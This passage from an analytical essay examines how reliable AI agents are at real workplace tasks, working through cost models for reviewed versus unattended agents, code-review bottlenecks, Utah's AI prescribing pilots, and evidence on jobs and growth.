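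Naam derives the benchmark horizons in his comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. He uses estimates that convert a model's score on the index into a METR time horizon. For the most capable models of September 1, this gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The smaller ratios, 33 and 41, come from matching each company's records with the models it was using, which had benchmark horizons of between six and seven hours.

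OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's estimate. METR's curve has two unknowns, so two points determine it. If tasks in the two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour bands are treated as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the bands' geometric midpoints), OpenAI's October rates of 46% and 35% give a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The latter is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so he seems to have read OpenAI's data fairly.

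His figure is fragile, though, because he extrapolated to tasks of a few minutes from results on tasks of several hours. If the success rate on the longer band had been 32% instead of 35%, the same calculation would put the 80% horizon at 28 minutes but barely change the 50% horizon.

Naam answers three objections to his comparison. One is that the Epoch index may be a poor way to estimate time horizons. This objection has some merit, since Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index but finished 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. But replacing the index with METR's measurements changes little. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours. If its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, as was typical in 2025, it is eight hours, which is 40 times Naam's 12 minutes, or 30 times the 16 minutes calculated above. The objection weakens the ratio of 133 more, which compares OpenAI's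 everyday records with an estimate for the best models anywhere.

Another objection is that some requests at work are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to reproduce a result that was a fluke. Benchmark builders try to leave such tasks out. If a tenth of requests are impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which shortens its 80% horizon by a factor of two to three. If a fifth are impossible, even an agent that never makes a mistake can't reliably reach 80% on tasks of any length. Nobody has published the actual share of impossible requests.

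The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Naam has little data on Anthropic and complains, with some justification, that this is because the company publishes less. The *Remote Labor Index* gives a hint of how large its lead could be. Fable 5.2 scored 41% on it, while GPT-6 Astra, an older model, scored 21%. If METR's curve applied to the index's projects, Fable's time horizon would be about three times as long as Astra's, which would narrow a 33-fold gap to about 11-fold.

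Familiarity with the code is a simpler explanation, and it accounts for more of the gap than any of these. Kwa and colleagues measured how long tasks take skilled newcomers, while an estimate of how long a job would take at OpenAI probably assumes someone who knows the company's code. In METR's comparison, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about 18 times the one that OpenAI's records imply, so familiarity could explain the whole gap at that success rate, but only if its effect is at the top of METR's range. At an 80% success rate, familiarity and a few impossible requests could together account for a factor of 33.

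The benchmarks may therefore measure quite accurately how well an agent does as a newcomer with a solvable problem. Naam's practical point still stands, because a firm wants to replace hours of work by its own employees, who know the firm. Employees also get impossible requests, and a good employee will report that a bug they were asked to fix doesn't exist.

A constant 33-fold gap would delay dependable agents by about 18 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings and the benchmarks' pace is one doubling every 3.6 months. Naam's claim that the gap is widening therefore matters more than its size, since a growing gap would make the delay longer.

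The evidence on that is mixed. Applying the same calculation to OpenAI's March figures gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes, so the horizon doubled about every five months up to October. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. This agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than forecast, and resembles the slow progress in reliability that Rabanser and colleagues found. But the 80% figures are less robust than the 50% figures, and changes in what researchers delegated could have distorted both.

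Freelance work shows no sign of a widening gap between agents' time horizons on real projects and on METR's own tasks. GPT-5 scored 1.7% on the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. If every project took 11.5 hours, roughly the median, METR's curve would give GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 4 to 12 minutes on this work, 12 to 32 times shorter than its horizon on METR's tasks. For GPT-6 Astra a year later, the same method gives two to three hours, or 13 to 18 times shorter. Treating all the projects as equally long is crude, but if the gap were growing every month, the growth should have been visible after a year.

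On balance, Naam is right about the size of the gap at OpenAI and Google but has not yet shown that it is growing. Even a steady gap would affect the middle version of the sequencing claim. METR's horizons suggested that agents would do a day's work with 99% reliability between the end of 2027 and early 2029. If workplace horizons stay 33 times shorter, that range would shift to between mid-2029 and the second half of 2030, and the lag behind expert-level answers would grow to between four and a half and six years.

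## When it pays to let an agent work unattended

A firm can use agents before they reach 99% reliability by having someone review the work or, for some jobs, by accepting a few bad results. A manager can decide with a rough comparison of costs.

Suppose a task takes an employee eight hours and costs $400 by hand. An agent charges $20 to attempt it and succeeds with probability *p*. Reviewing the result takes two hours and costs $100. If the reviewer catches every failure, and an employee then redoes the work from scratch, a reviewed agent costs on average

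20 + 100 + (1 − *p*) × 400.

If nobody reviews the work, the firm saves $100 but suffers whatever damage a bad result does. Call that damage *D*, including the cost of putting things right. An unattended agent then costs on average

20 + (1 − *p*) × *D*.

The reviewed agent breaks even with the employee at a success rate of 30%, and at 50% it saves $80. The unattended agent costs less than the employee only above 81% success if a failure costs $2,000, and only above 98% if a failure costs $20,000.

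Even those thresholds are too low for a firm that can arrange a review. At an 81% success rate, an unattended agent costs $400, the same as the employee, while a reviewed one costs $196. Dropping the review saves money only when the chance of failure is below 100/(*D* − 400), where *D* is the cost of a failure in dollars. The agent must therefore succeed about 94% of the time if a failure costs $2,000, and 99.5% of the time if it costs $20,000.

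| Agent's success rate | Person alone | Agent with review | Unattended, failure costs $2,000 | Unattended, failure costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $400 | $400 | $1,420 | $14,020 |
| 50% | $400 | $320 | $1,020 | $10,020 |
| 81% | $400 | $196 | $400 | $3,820 |
| 95% | $400 | $140 | $120 | $1,020 |
| 99% | $400 | $124 | $40 | $220 |
| 99.9% | $400 | $120 | $22 | $40 |

Agents seem to have crossed the first threshold recently. OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. At this example's prices, that rise would have taken a reviewed agent from costing $68 more than a person to costing $20 less. The real saving is probably larger, because people saved many of the other tasks by making a correction, which is cheaper than starting again.

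On METR's tidier tasks, a model with a 40-hour horizon completes eight-hour jobs about 80% of the time. If a failure costs $2,000, each job would cost an average of $420 without review and $200 with it. If METR's curve holds and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, success on those jobs would reach 94% in about eight months, which is high enough to make skipping review cheaper. It would reach 99.5% in about two years, which is high enough even if a failure costs $20,000. A tenfold increase in the cost of failure would therefore delay unattended work by roughly 16 months.

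Infante's *When Will AI Transform the Economy?* describes a similar pattern for a firm that translates books. A translator charges $18,000 per book, checking a perfect machine translation costs $6,000, and each wrong sentence that reaches readers costs the firm $50 in lost business. Machine translation with review starts to save money when a little over 35% of sentences are right, and cuts costs by about 20% when half are right. The savings then grow slowly until accuracy is in the high 90s, when publishing without a check suddenly becomes cheapest. Real tasks vary in difficulty and in the cost of errors, which would make the switch more gradual.

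### When people make mistakes too

The formulas assume that the employee never fails and that the reviewer never misses anything. Suppose the employee does bad work on 2% of tasks without anyone noticing, and the reviewer misses one in five of the agent's failures. If a failure costs $20,000, the employee's mistakes add an average of $400 per task, which brings the cost of doing the task by hand to $800.

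| Success rate the agent needs | $2,000 failures, perfect people | $2,000 failures, fallible people | $20,000 failures, perfect people | $20,000 failures, fallible people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed agent beats the person | 30% | 57% | 30% | 85% |
| Unattended agent beats the person | 81% | 79% | 98% | 96% |
| Unattended agent beats the reviewed one | 94% | 92% | 99.5% | 99.3% |

In this example, human error only slightly lowers the success rate an agent needs to work unattended. If people never made mistakes, the required rate would approach 100% as failures became more expensive. It approaches 98% instead because an agent that fails no more often than the employee is good enough, however expensive the failures are.

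The larger change is to supervised work. A 30% success rate is enough only if the reviewer catches nearly every mistake or mistakes cost little. When a failure costs $20,000, an agent that fails 70% of the time gives a tired reviewer too many chances to miss one. Firms should adopt reviewed agents early for drafts and code, and much later for work like structural calculations.

### Review becomes the scarce input

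At a 50% success rate, each task in the example still takes six hours of human time: two for the review and an average of four for redoing failures. At 90% it takes 2.8 hours, and with a perfect agent it takes two. If somebody has to spend two hours checking each result, one person can therefore do at most four times as much work as before, however good or cheap the agent becomes. This is Gwern's limit on processes that wait for a human, in this case the reviewer.

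The best practical example is a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

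The company nearly reached its target after ten months. By then it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of human reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes written by AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable changes by the same developers.

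The lighter review did no obvious harm. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had many new projects and unlimited AI budgets, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound rather than a typical result.

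Data from Faros AI, a company that sells software that measures developers' work, suggest that the problem is common. In 2025, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose 91%, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports later Faros figures for 22,000 developers. Between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time in review rose 441.5% and merges without any review rose 31.3%. Bugs and incidents also grew several times faster than individual developers' gains, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research. Faros has an interest in finding problems that its software can measure, and much else may have changed between the two periods, but He's results on review show the same trend.

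*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found a different pattern in public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, where agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than people's in every month it examined. Agents' pull requests were also less likely to be reviewed, although that difference was shrinking. A project can evidently avoid a queue by skipping review. It can also turn work away. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for.

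Better review tools would relieve the bottleneck but also postpone unattended work. If review cost $50 instead of $100, a reviewed agent would break even at 18% success instead of 30%. But if failures cost $2,000, an unattended agent would then need 97% success instead of 94% to beat the reviewed one, because skipping the review would save less.

### What the developer trials found

A manager who wants to use the formula needs to know how much time people save, but people are bad at judging this themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial from early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%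 and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but AI had actually increased it by 19%. If a task cost $400 without AI, a manager who relied on the programmers' later estimate would have put its cost with AI at $320, when it was really $476.

The slowdown was partly due to unreliable output. The programmers accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced, most said they had to make major changes to its code, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add. Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not apply to newer projects or better models.

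METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the ten developers returning from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, while the 47 new ones finished 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, and the one for returning developers ran from 38% faster to 9% slower.

The true gain was probably larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks that benefited most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task took. METR called the result "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.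 It is more confident about the direction, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially.

Workers' own estimates of AI's benefit have risen too. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers said AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, compared with 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

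He's results may explain why short trials find small effects. Developers at that company completed only about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and their output nearly doubled only after roughly nine months of use. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, which resemble the mature projects in METR's first trial. On this evidence, supervised agents went from slowing some skilled users down to saving most of them time in about a year, well before anyone could leave agents alone with the same work.

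### Cheap, visible and reversible errors

In the example, dropping the review saves money when a failure causes less than 400 + 100/(1 − *p*) dollars of damage, where *p* is the agent's success rate. That threshold is $600 at 50% success, $1,400 at 90% and $10,400 at 99%. So a mediocre agent can work unattended when mistakes cost little more than doing the job again.

Letting an agent work unattended is most likely to be worthwhile where its mistakes are visible and reversible. If an agent sorts a landscaping firm's receipts into the wrong folders, the owner will notice when one is missing and can move it. If it files a wrong tax return, the mistake may go unnoticed for years while interest builds up on the unpaid tax. Visible mistakes also let the firm learn the agent's real success rate, because errors that nobody notices are counted as successes until an audit finds them.

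Agents already do some unattended work in software, where mistakes are fairly easy to find and undo. At He's company, nearly a third of pull requests had no human reviewer by the spring of 2026, and the company had begun to let some through on an AI's approval. But the median AI-written change altered only 66 lines. These are small tasks, some way short of the day's work that the middle version of the sequencing claim uses as its test.

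### Utah's prescribing pilots

Medicine is a harder case, because a mistake can injure a patient, who may not notice it. In January 2026 Utah suspended some of its rules so that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions. Patients pay $4 to renew a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed to them, and the service covers about 190 medicines for conditions such as asthma and high blood pressure. Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). After that the AI works alone and refers difficult cases to a clinician, while physicians check a random sample of about 10%, according to Mondaq.

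At $150 an hour, a physician who spends two minutes on a request costs $5, which is more than the patient paid. At that price, the service makes business sense only if most requests eventually go through without a physician.

The stages also provide evidence about errors of different frequency. Legion Health's similar pilot for psychiatric medicines can proceed only if physicians agree with more than 98% of the first 250 renewals, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. That is a reasonable test for common mistakes, though an AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would still pass about one time in eight. Rare mistakes are harder to catch this way, because a dangerous error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance of not appearing in the first 250 and a 29% chance of not appearing in the first 1,250. The random sampling therefore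 has to continue for as long as the AI works alone.

Physicians' trade bodies and regulators disagreed about whether even this was cautious enough. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine was about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as arriving at an answer. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which said the state had not consulted it, recommended suspending the programme immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one.

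Progress has been slow. After about three months, a clinician still had to authorise every request, and the state had no strong evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state also had no reports of serious safety incidents. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or about a quarter.

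Doctronic says its AI agreed with human doctors 97% of the time. The AI was not necessarily wrong the other 3% of the time, because doctors also disagree with each other. A State of Utah presentation on early results reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. The simple formula leaves out this comparison with fallible people, which favours the AI, at least for routine renewals.

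*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah went further in October and let an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne, at prices from $4.99 a month. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician checks a sample each week. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only among approved creams and similar treatments, and that the pilot excludes severe acne and pills.

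These limits keep the damage small. A patient given an unsuitable cream will probably see a rash and stop using it, and a physician who reads the record the next day can still change the treatment. Reviewing decisions afterwards is useful only when there is still time to reverse them, so the same schedule would make no sense for surgery.

### Who pays when an agent is wrong

The damage in the formula is the amount that the firm using the agent has to pay, which depends on the law. Suppose a bad result does $20,000 of harm, but $18,000 of it falls on customers who can't recover their money. The firm will count only its own $2,000 loss and stop reviewing the agent's work at 94% success, whereas counting everyone's losses would require 99.5%. If the customers can sue for their losses, the firm's threshold rises to 99.5%.

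Utah appears to have had this problem in mind. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla makes the company fully responsible for monitoring its AI, forbids it to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service, and leaves injured patients free to sue under other laws. The state can't waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it was unclear whether Nolla's system counts as a medical device that needs federal approval.

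Because of liability, equally difficult work requires different success rates in different trades. A translator who gets a sentence wrong may lose a customer, while an accountant or a physician who makes a mistake may also be sued and lose the licence to practise. If a failure costs $1 million, the success rate must reach 99.99% before skipping a $100 review saves money, according to the example's formula.

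Firms usually insure against losses of that size, and Utah's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires companies to supply an insurance policy before the state approves a pilot. But an insurer needs to know how often the agent fails. If each failure costs $20,000, a 0.5% failure rate means an expected loss of $100 per task, and a 2% rate means $400. An insurer that can't tell which rate is right will probably charge close to $400. With a $400 premium and the $20 fee, the agent would cost more than the employee even if its true failure rate were 0.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 tasks in a row without a failure.

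Insurers also have to worry about many customers making the same mistake at once. A thousand firms that use the same model might all misread the same rule on the same morning, which is unlikely to happen with a thousand accountants. This could keep premiums high even after agents fail less often than people do.

### The long wait for driverless cars

Self-driving cars are the best-known example of machines that worked impressively for years before they could run unsupervised. Waymo's cars completed demonstration routes without human help in 2010. Infante says the company could remove the safety monitor about 15 years later, though ten years may be fairer, since Waymo had run a limited service without monitors around Phoenix since 2020. Driver assistance kept improving in the meantime, but someone still had to stay alert behind the wheel.

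Infante argues that each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, costs more and takes longer than the one before. On METR's curve, each additional nine would instead take about the same time, roughly 14 months, if the curve held at such high reliability and horizons kept doubling at the present pace. If self-driving cars are the better guide, estimates of when agents will be dependable enough for dangerous or expensive work are too early.

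A car journey, unlike office work, can't be reviewed afterwards and sent back for corrections. A safety monitor has to watch the whole trip, so supervising a self-driving taxi costs about as much as driving it and saves no labour. Self-driving companies therefore had to pay for years of development before they could save any drivers' wages. An office agent whose work is reviewed can start saving money at a success rate of 30% to 60% when mistakes are fairly cheap, and each correction could be used to train the next version.

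Early savings also weaken the incentive to remove the last human. In the example, using the agent with human review has already cut the cost per task from $400 to about $120, so letting it work unattended at 99.9% success saves only another $80 to $98. A taxi company, by contrast, saves the entire wage when it removes the monitor. An office's stronger reason to stop reviewing every result is that it can then take on more than four times the work without hiring anyone.

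## What the order implies for jobs and growth

Suppose an accountant prepares tax returns for forty small firms, including the landscaping firm. An oracle-like system can explain within seconds how the tax rules apply to a new van, which saves the accountant some reading. The accountant still has to chase receipts, find out what the owner meant by "like last year", decide the doubtful cases and sign the return. If an agent did all of that dependably, the forty firms would have little reason to keep paying the accountant.

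A job is a bundle of tasks, so what happens to the worker depends largely on the tasks that nobody has automated yet.

### The tasks that remain

The economist Michael Kremer used the term "O-ring" for work in which one bad step can spoil all the others, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) works out what happens when machines take over some of the steps.

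In their model, a job's output is the quality of every task multiplied together, and the worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains the simplest case, in which a task's quality is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. When a machine takes over a task, the worker has more time for the rest. Suppose that an even split of the day gives each of *n* tasks a quality of 1, and that machines take over *k* of them at quality *θ*. Output is then

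*θ*^*k* × (*n*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*).

The table applies this to an eight-hour day with four tasks: collecting records, sorting expenses, filling in forms and advising owners on doubtful cases.

| Tasks automated | Accountant's time per remaining task | Output if the machine is as good as the accountant was | Output if it is 20% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 1 | 1 |
| One | 2 hours 40 minutes | 2.4 | 1.9 |
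| Two | 4 hours | 4 | 2.6 |
| Three | 8 hours | 4 | 2.0 |
| All four | | 1 | 0.4 |

Partial automation makes the accountant much more productive, even if the machine does worse work than the accountant. The figures rest on the generous assumption that spending twice as long on a client's question makes the answer twice as good. If extra time helped less, the gains would be smaller, but a machine as good as the accountant would still raise output until it took over the last task.

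A machine that does all four tasks produces only what the unaided accountant did, but it doesn't need the accountant, and its owner can run as many copies as the computing budget allows. The accountant's value can therefore rise as AI improves, then collapse once AI can do all four tasks. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, reaches the same result for complex tasks in general. Automating some steps raises demand for human work on the others, but automating all of them lowers demand for human work.

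Making accountants more productive doesn't necessarily create more jobs for them. The landscaping firm files one return a year however cheap returns become, so if each accountant can handle four times as many, most accountants will need to sell something else, perhaps advice that small firms could not previously afford. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* also argues that employers have the strongest incentive to automate jobs with few tasks, because automating one more task may eliminate the whole wage. It therefore expresses more concern about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants, although AI can already help with far more of a consultant's work.

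Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes an accounting clerk who loses the routine bookkeeping to software but keeps the unusual cases and the clients. Fewer people can do the remaining work, so wages may rise while employment falls. If software instead took over the hardest part of a job, more people would qualify for it, and wages might fall while employment rose.

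### Free answers in an economy of weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. Its results depend on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. When *σ* is below 1, every task is a "weak link" that limits total output, so even an unlimited supply of free tax advice can't make up for a lack of lawn mowing.

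Suppose that the tasks behind a share *s* of GDP became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. GDP would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If *σ* is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. If it is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be less than 1%. They estimate that cognitive work, roughly what people can do remotely on a computer, makes up a third of GDP. With *σ* at 0.3, making all of it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

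That conclusion depends on the value of *σ*. At 0.75, the same change would more than triple GDP. The calculation also assumes the freed workers stay idle, and output would rise further if they took up other work. Still, it shows how a machine could be extremely good at one kind of work while the economy grew only modestly.

Together with the sequencing claim, the models imply some testable predictions for the years when AI answers well but can't yet act dependably. Use should spread widely, because asking a question takes only an account and a minute, and the person asking can ignore a bad answer. Measured productivity should rise only a little. If producing answers accounts for a tenth of GDP and answers became completely free, GDP would rise by about 4.6% at Jones and Tonetti's preferred *σ*, or less than 1% a year if spread over five years.

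Junior staff should suffer first, because an oracle-like system does much the same work as they do. A trainee accountant, for example, looks up rules and drafts replies for someone senior to check. The senior accountant's work consists more of deciding, dealing with clients and taking responsibility, so it should become more valuable. This last prediction is the least certain. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model tools that replace skill at carrying out work, and find that whether such a tool makes judgement more valuable depends on the tool.

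### What firms report

The prediction of wide use has held up. More than half of US businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The US Census Bureau's figures are lower. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts them up to early October, when about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, up from around 30% in February. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the share was between 21% and 24%. The bureau counts only firms that used AI in the previous two weeks, which is a stricter test than paying for it. (Since late October it has asked firms about "Super Intelligence" instead, to comply with an executive order. This is unlikely to make the answers clearer.)

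Most of this use is light. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia early in the year for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of the firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or roughly half a percent a year, which is about as modest as the gain estimated from the weak-link arithmetic.

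Employment has barely moved either. In a Census Bureau survey that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their headcount, 2.3% said it had increased it and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, takes this as good news so far. But the answers look noisy, since two years earlier 5.4% of firms reported that AI had increased or reduced their headcount, when only about 5% used AI at all.

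Labour's share of income should help show whether human work is still the bottleneck. In the working-paper version of *Automation, Partial and Full*, workers' share of output rises while automation is partial and falls once it is complete, so a rising share would suggest that it is. But Jones and Tonetti's figures for US private business show labour's share falling from 67% in 2000 to 58% in 2023, mostly before ChatGPT existed. Something else was evidently pushing it down, so a further fall since then wouldn't by itself show that agents are replacing people. The long decline also doesn't support the hope that scarce human judgement will earn workers a larger share.

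### The canaries and their critics

The best evidence of pressure on junior work comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as software engineering and customer service. After allowing for changes that affected whole firms, they found that these workers' employment fell 16% relative to that of young people in less exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers held steady.

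The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* adds data up to June and uses a simpler measure. It finds that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The 19% is a gap between the two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment grew by 10% in the less exposed group, it would have shrunk by 11% in the exposed group. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs.

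The employment declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI as a substitute for human work. Where they mostly use it to assist workers, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. Both findings fit the idea that AI that answers questions competes with junior workers and helps their bosses. But employers have adjusted employment rather than base pay, so there is little sign yet of higher pay for judgement.

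Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses, and they call their findings early indicators, not proof that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for rising interest rates, but it narrows when they allow for education. Part of the gap opened before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese essay on young people's difficulties at work, adds that the revised results depend more on the choice of statistical model once the researchers allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring. The essay puts the gap on the simpler measure at 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in a year.

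In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no comparable damage in a national household survey. They looked at June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were entering the job market and AI was common enough for an effect to be plausible. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion. They found some evidence, however, that unemployment rose more in occupations that people can do remotely.

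Both findings could be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop is missing from a software firm's payroll but isn't unemployed. Household surveys also include relatively few recent graduates in any one occupation, so they could miss a moderate effect. The findings suggest that young people are finding it harder to enter certain occupations, that AI is probably part of the reason, and that most of them are still finding work.

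冷眸's essay describes a problem that would take longer to appear. Junior staff learn judgement by doing searches, first drafts and spreadsheets, the tasks that firms now give to AI. An accountancy practice that hires no trainees saves money this year. If other practices do the same, experienced accountants will be scarce in ten years, unless agents have replaced them by then.

### Slow adoption would look much the same

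Slow adoption by firms would also explain most of these facts, even if agents were perfectly dependable. A tool that doubled somebody's speed for 1.5 hours a week would raise their output by less than 4%. Firms also have to buy software, change who does what and persuade staff to use it, and productivity may not rise until they have. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) lists three separate reasons to expect gradual change: AI can't do some of the work, it does other work unreliably, and firms take a long time to adopt it.

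National statistics can't separate these reasons, but firms that adopt AI eagerly offer a better test. OpenAI has few barriers to using its own agents, yet in October they finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention, so reliability is clearly a limit there. For the many firms whose managers use AI for a few minutes a day, low adoption is probably the tighter constraint, and better agents alone would not change much in the short run.

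The gap for young workers is harder to explain by slow adoption, since a technology nobody uses shouldn't affect hiring. The gap could still have other causes, including trends that began before chatbots.

### How long until AI can do all remote work?

Erdil based his 20-year estimate partly on revenue. He estimated that jobs people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide. He assumed AI would have automated remote work when the industry earned about that much. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years if its revenue kept growing at its average percentage rate. But since early 2023 it had added a steady $20 billion or so in annual revenue each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion.

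Erdil chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. Nvidia needed roughly seven doublings, which on this path would take as long as 26 at the original pace. Erdil's precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s before growth slowed tenfold.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI will earn as much as the people it replaces. If agents did all remote work for a tenth of the wages, the target would be $2 trillion, and AI earnings would reach it in about a quarter of the time, assuming the same slowing growth.

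He expects agents to have little of the speed advantage that computers have at arithmetic, so he assumes they will need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people they replace. His rough guess is that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. He estimates that in 20 years, $10 trillion of annual spending could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips had about one two-thousandth of the computing power of all human brains.

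Matching all human brains is too high a bar, however, because most people don't work remotely and nobody works every hour of the week. If one person in ten did remote work for 40 hours a week, chip capacity would need to grow about 50-fold from its 2024 level instead of 2,000-fold. Erdil's assumptions therefore allow a much earlier date than the one he chose.

His stronger evidence for a lag was that in early 2025 the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each of its best chips, close to the world's economic output per person. Since ChatGPT came out, models had become far better at answering questions, which had brought in more customers but had not raised revenue per chip.

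Jones and Tonetti ask how fast the economy would grow, which is a separate question from when AI could do the work. They find that if AI continues the past pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even in this fast case, explosive growth takes decades because the last few tasks that need people limit how fast the whole economy can grow.

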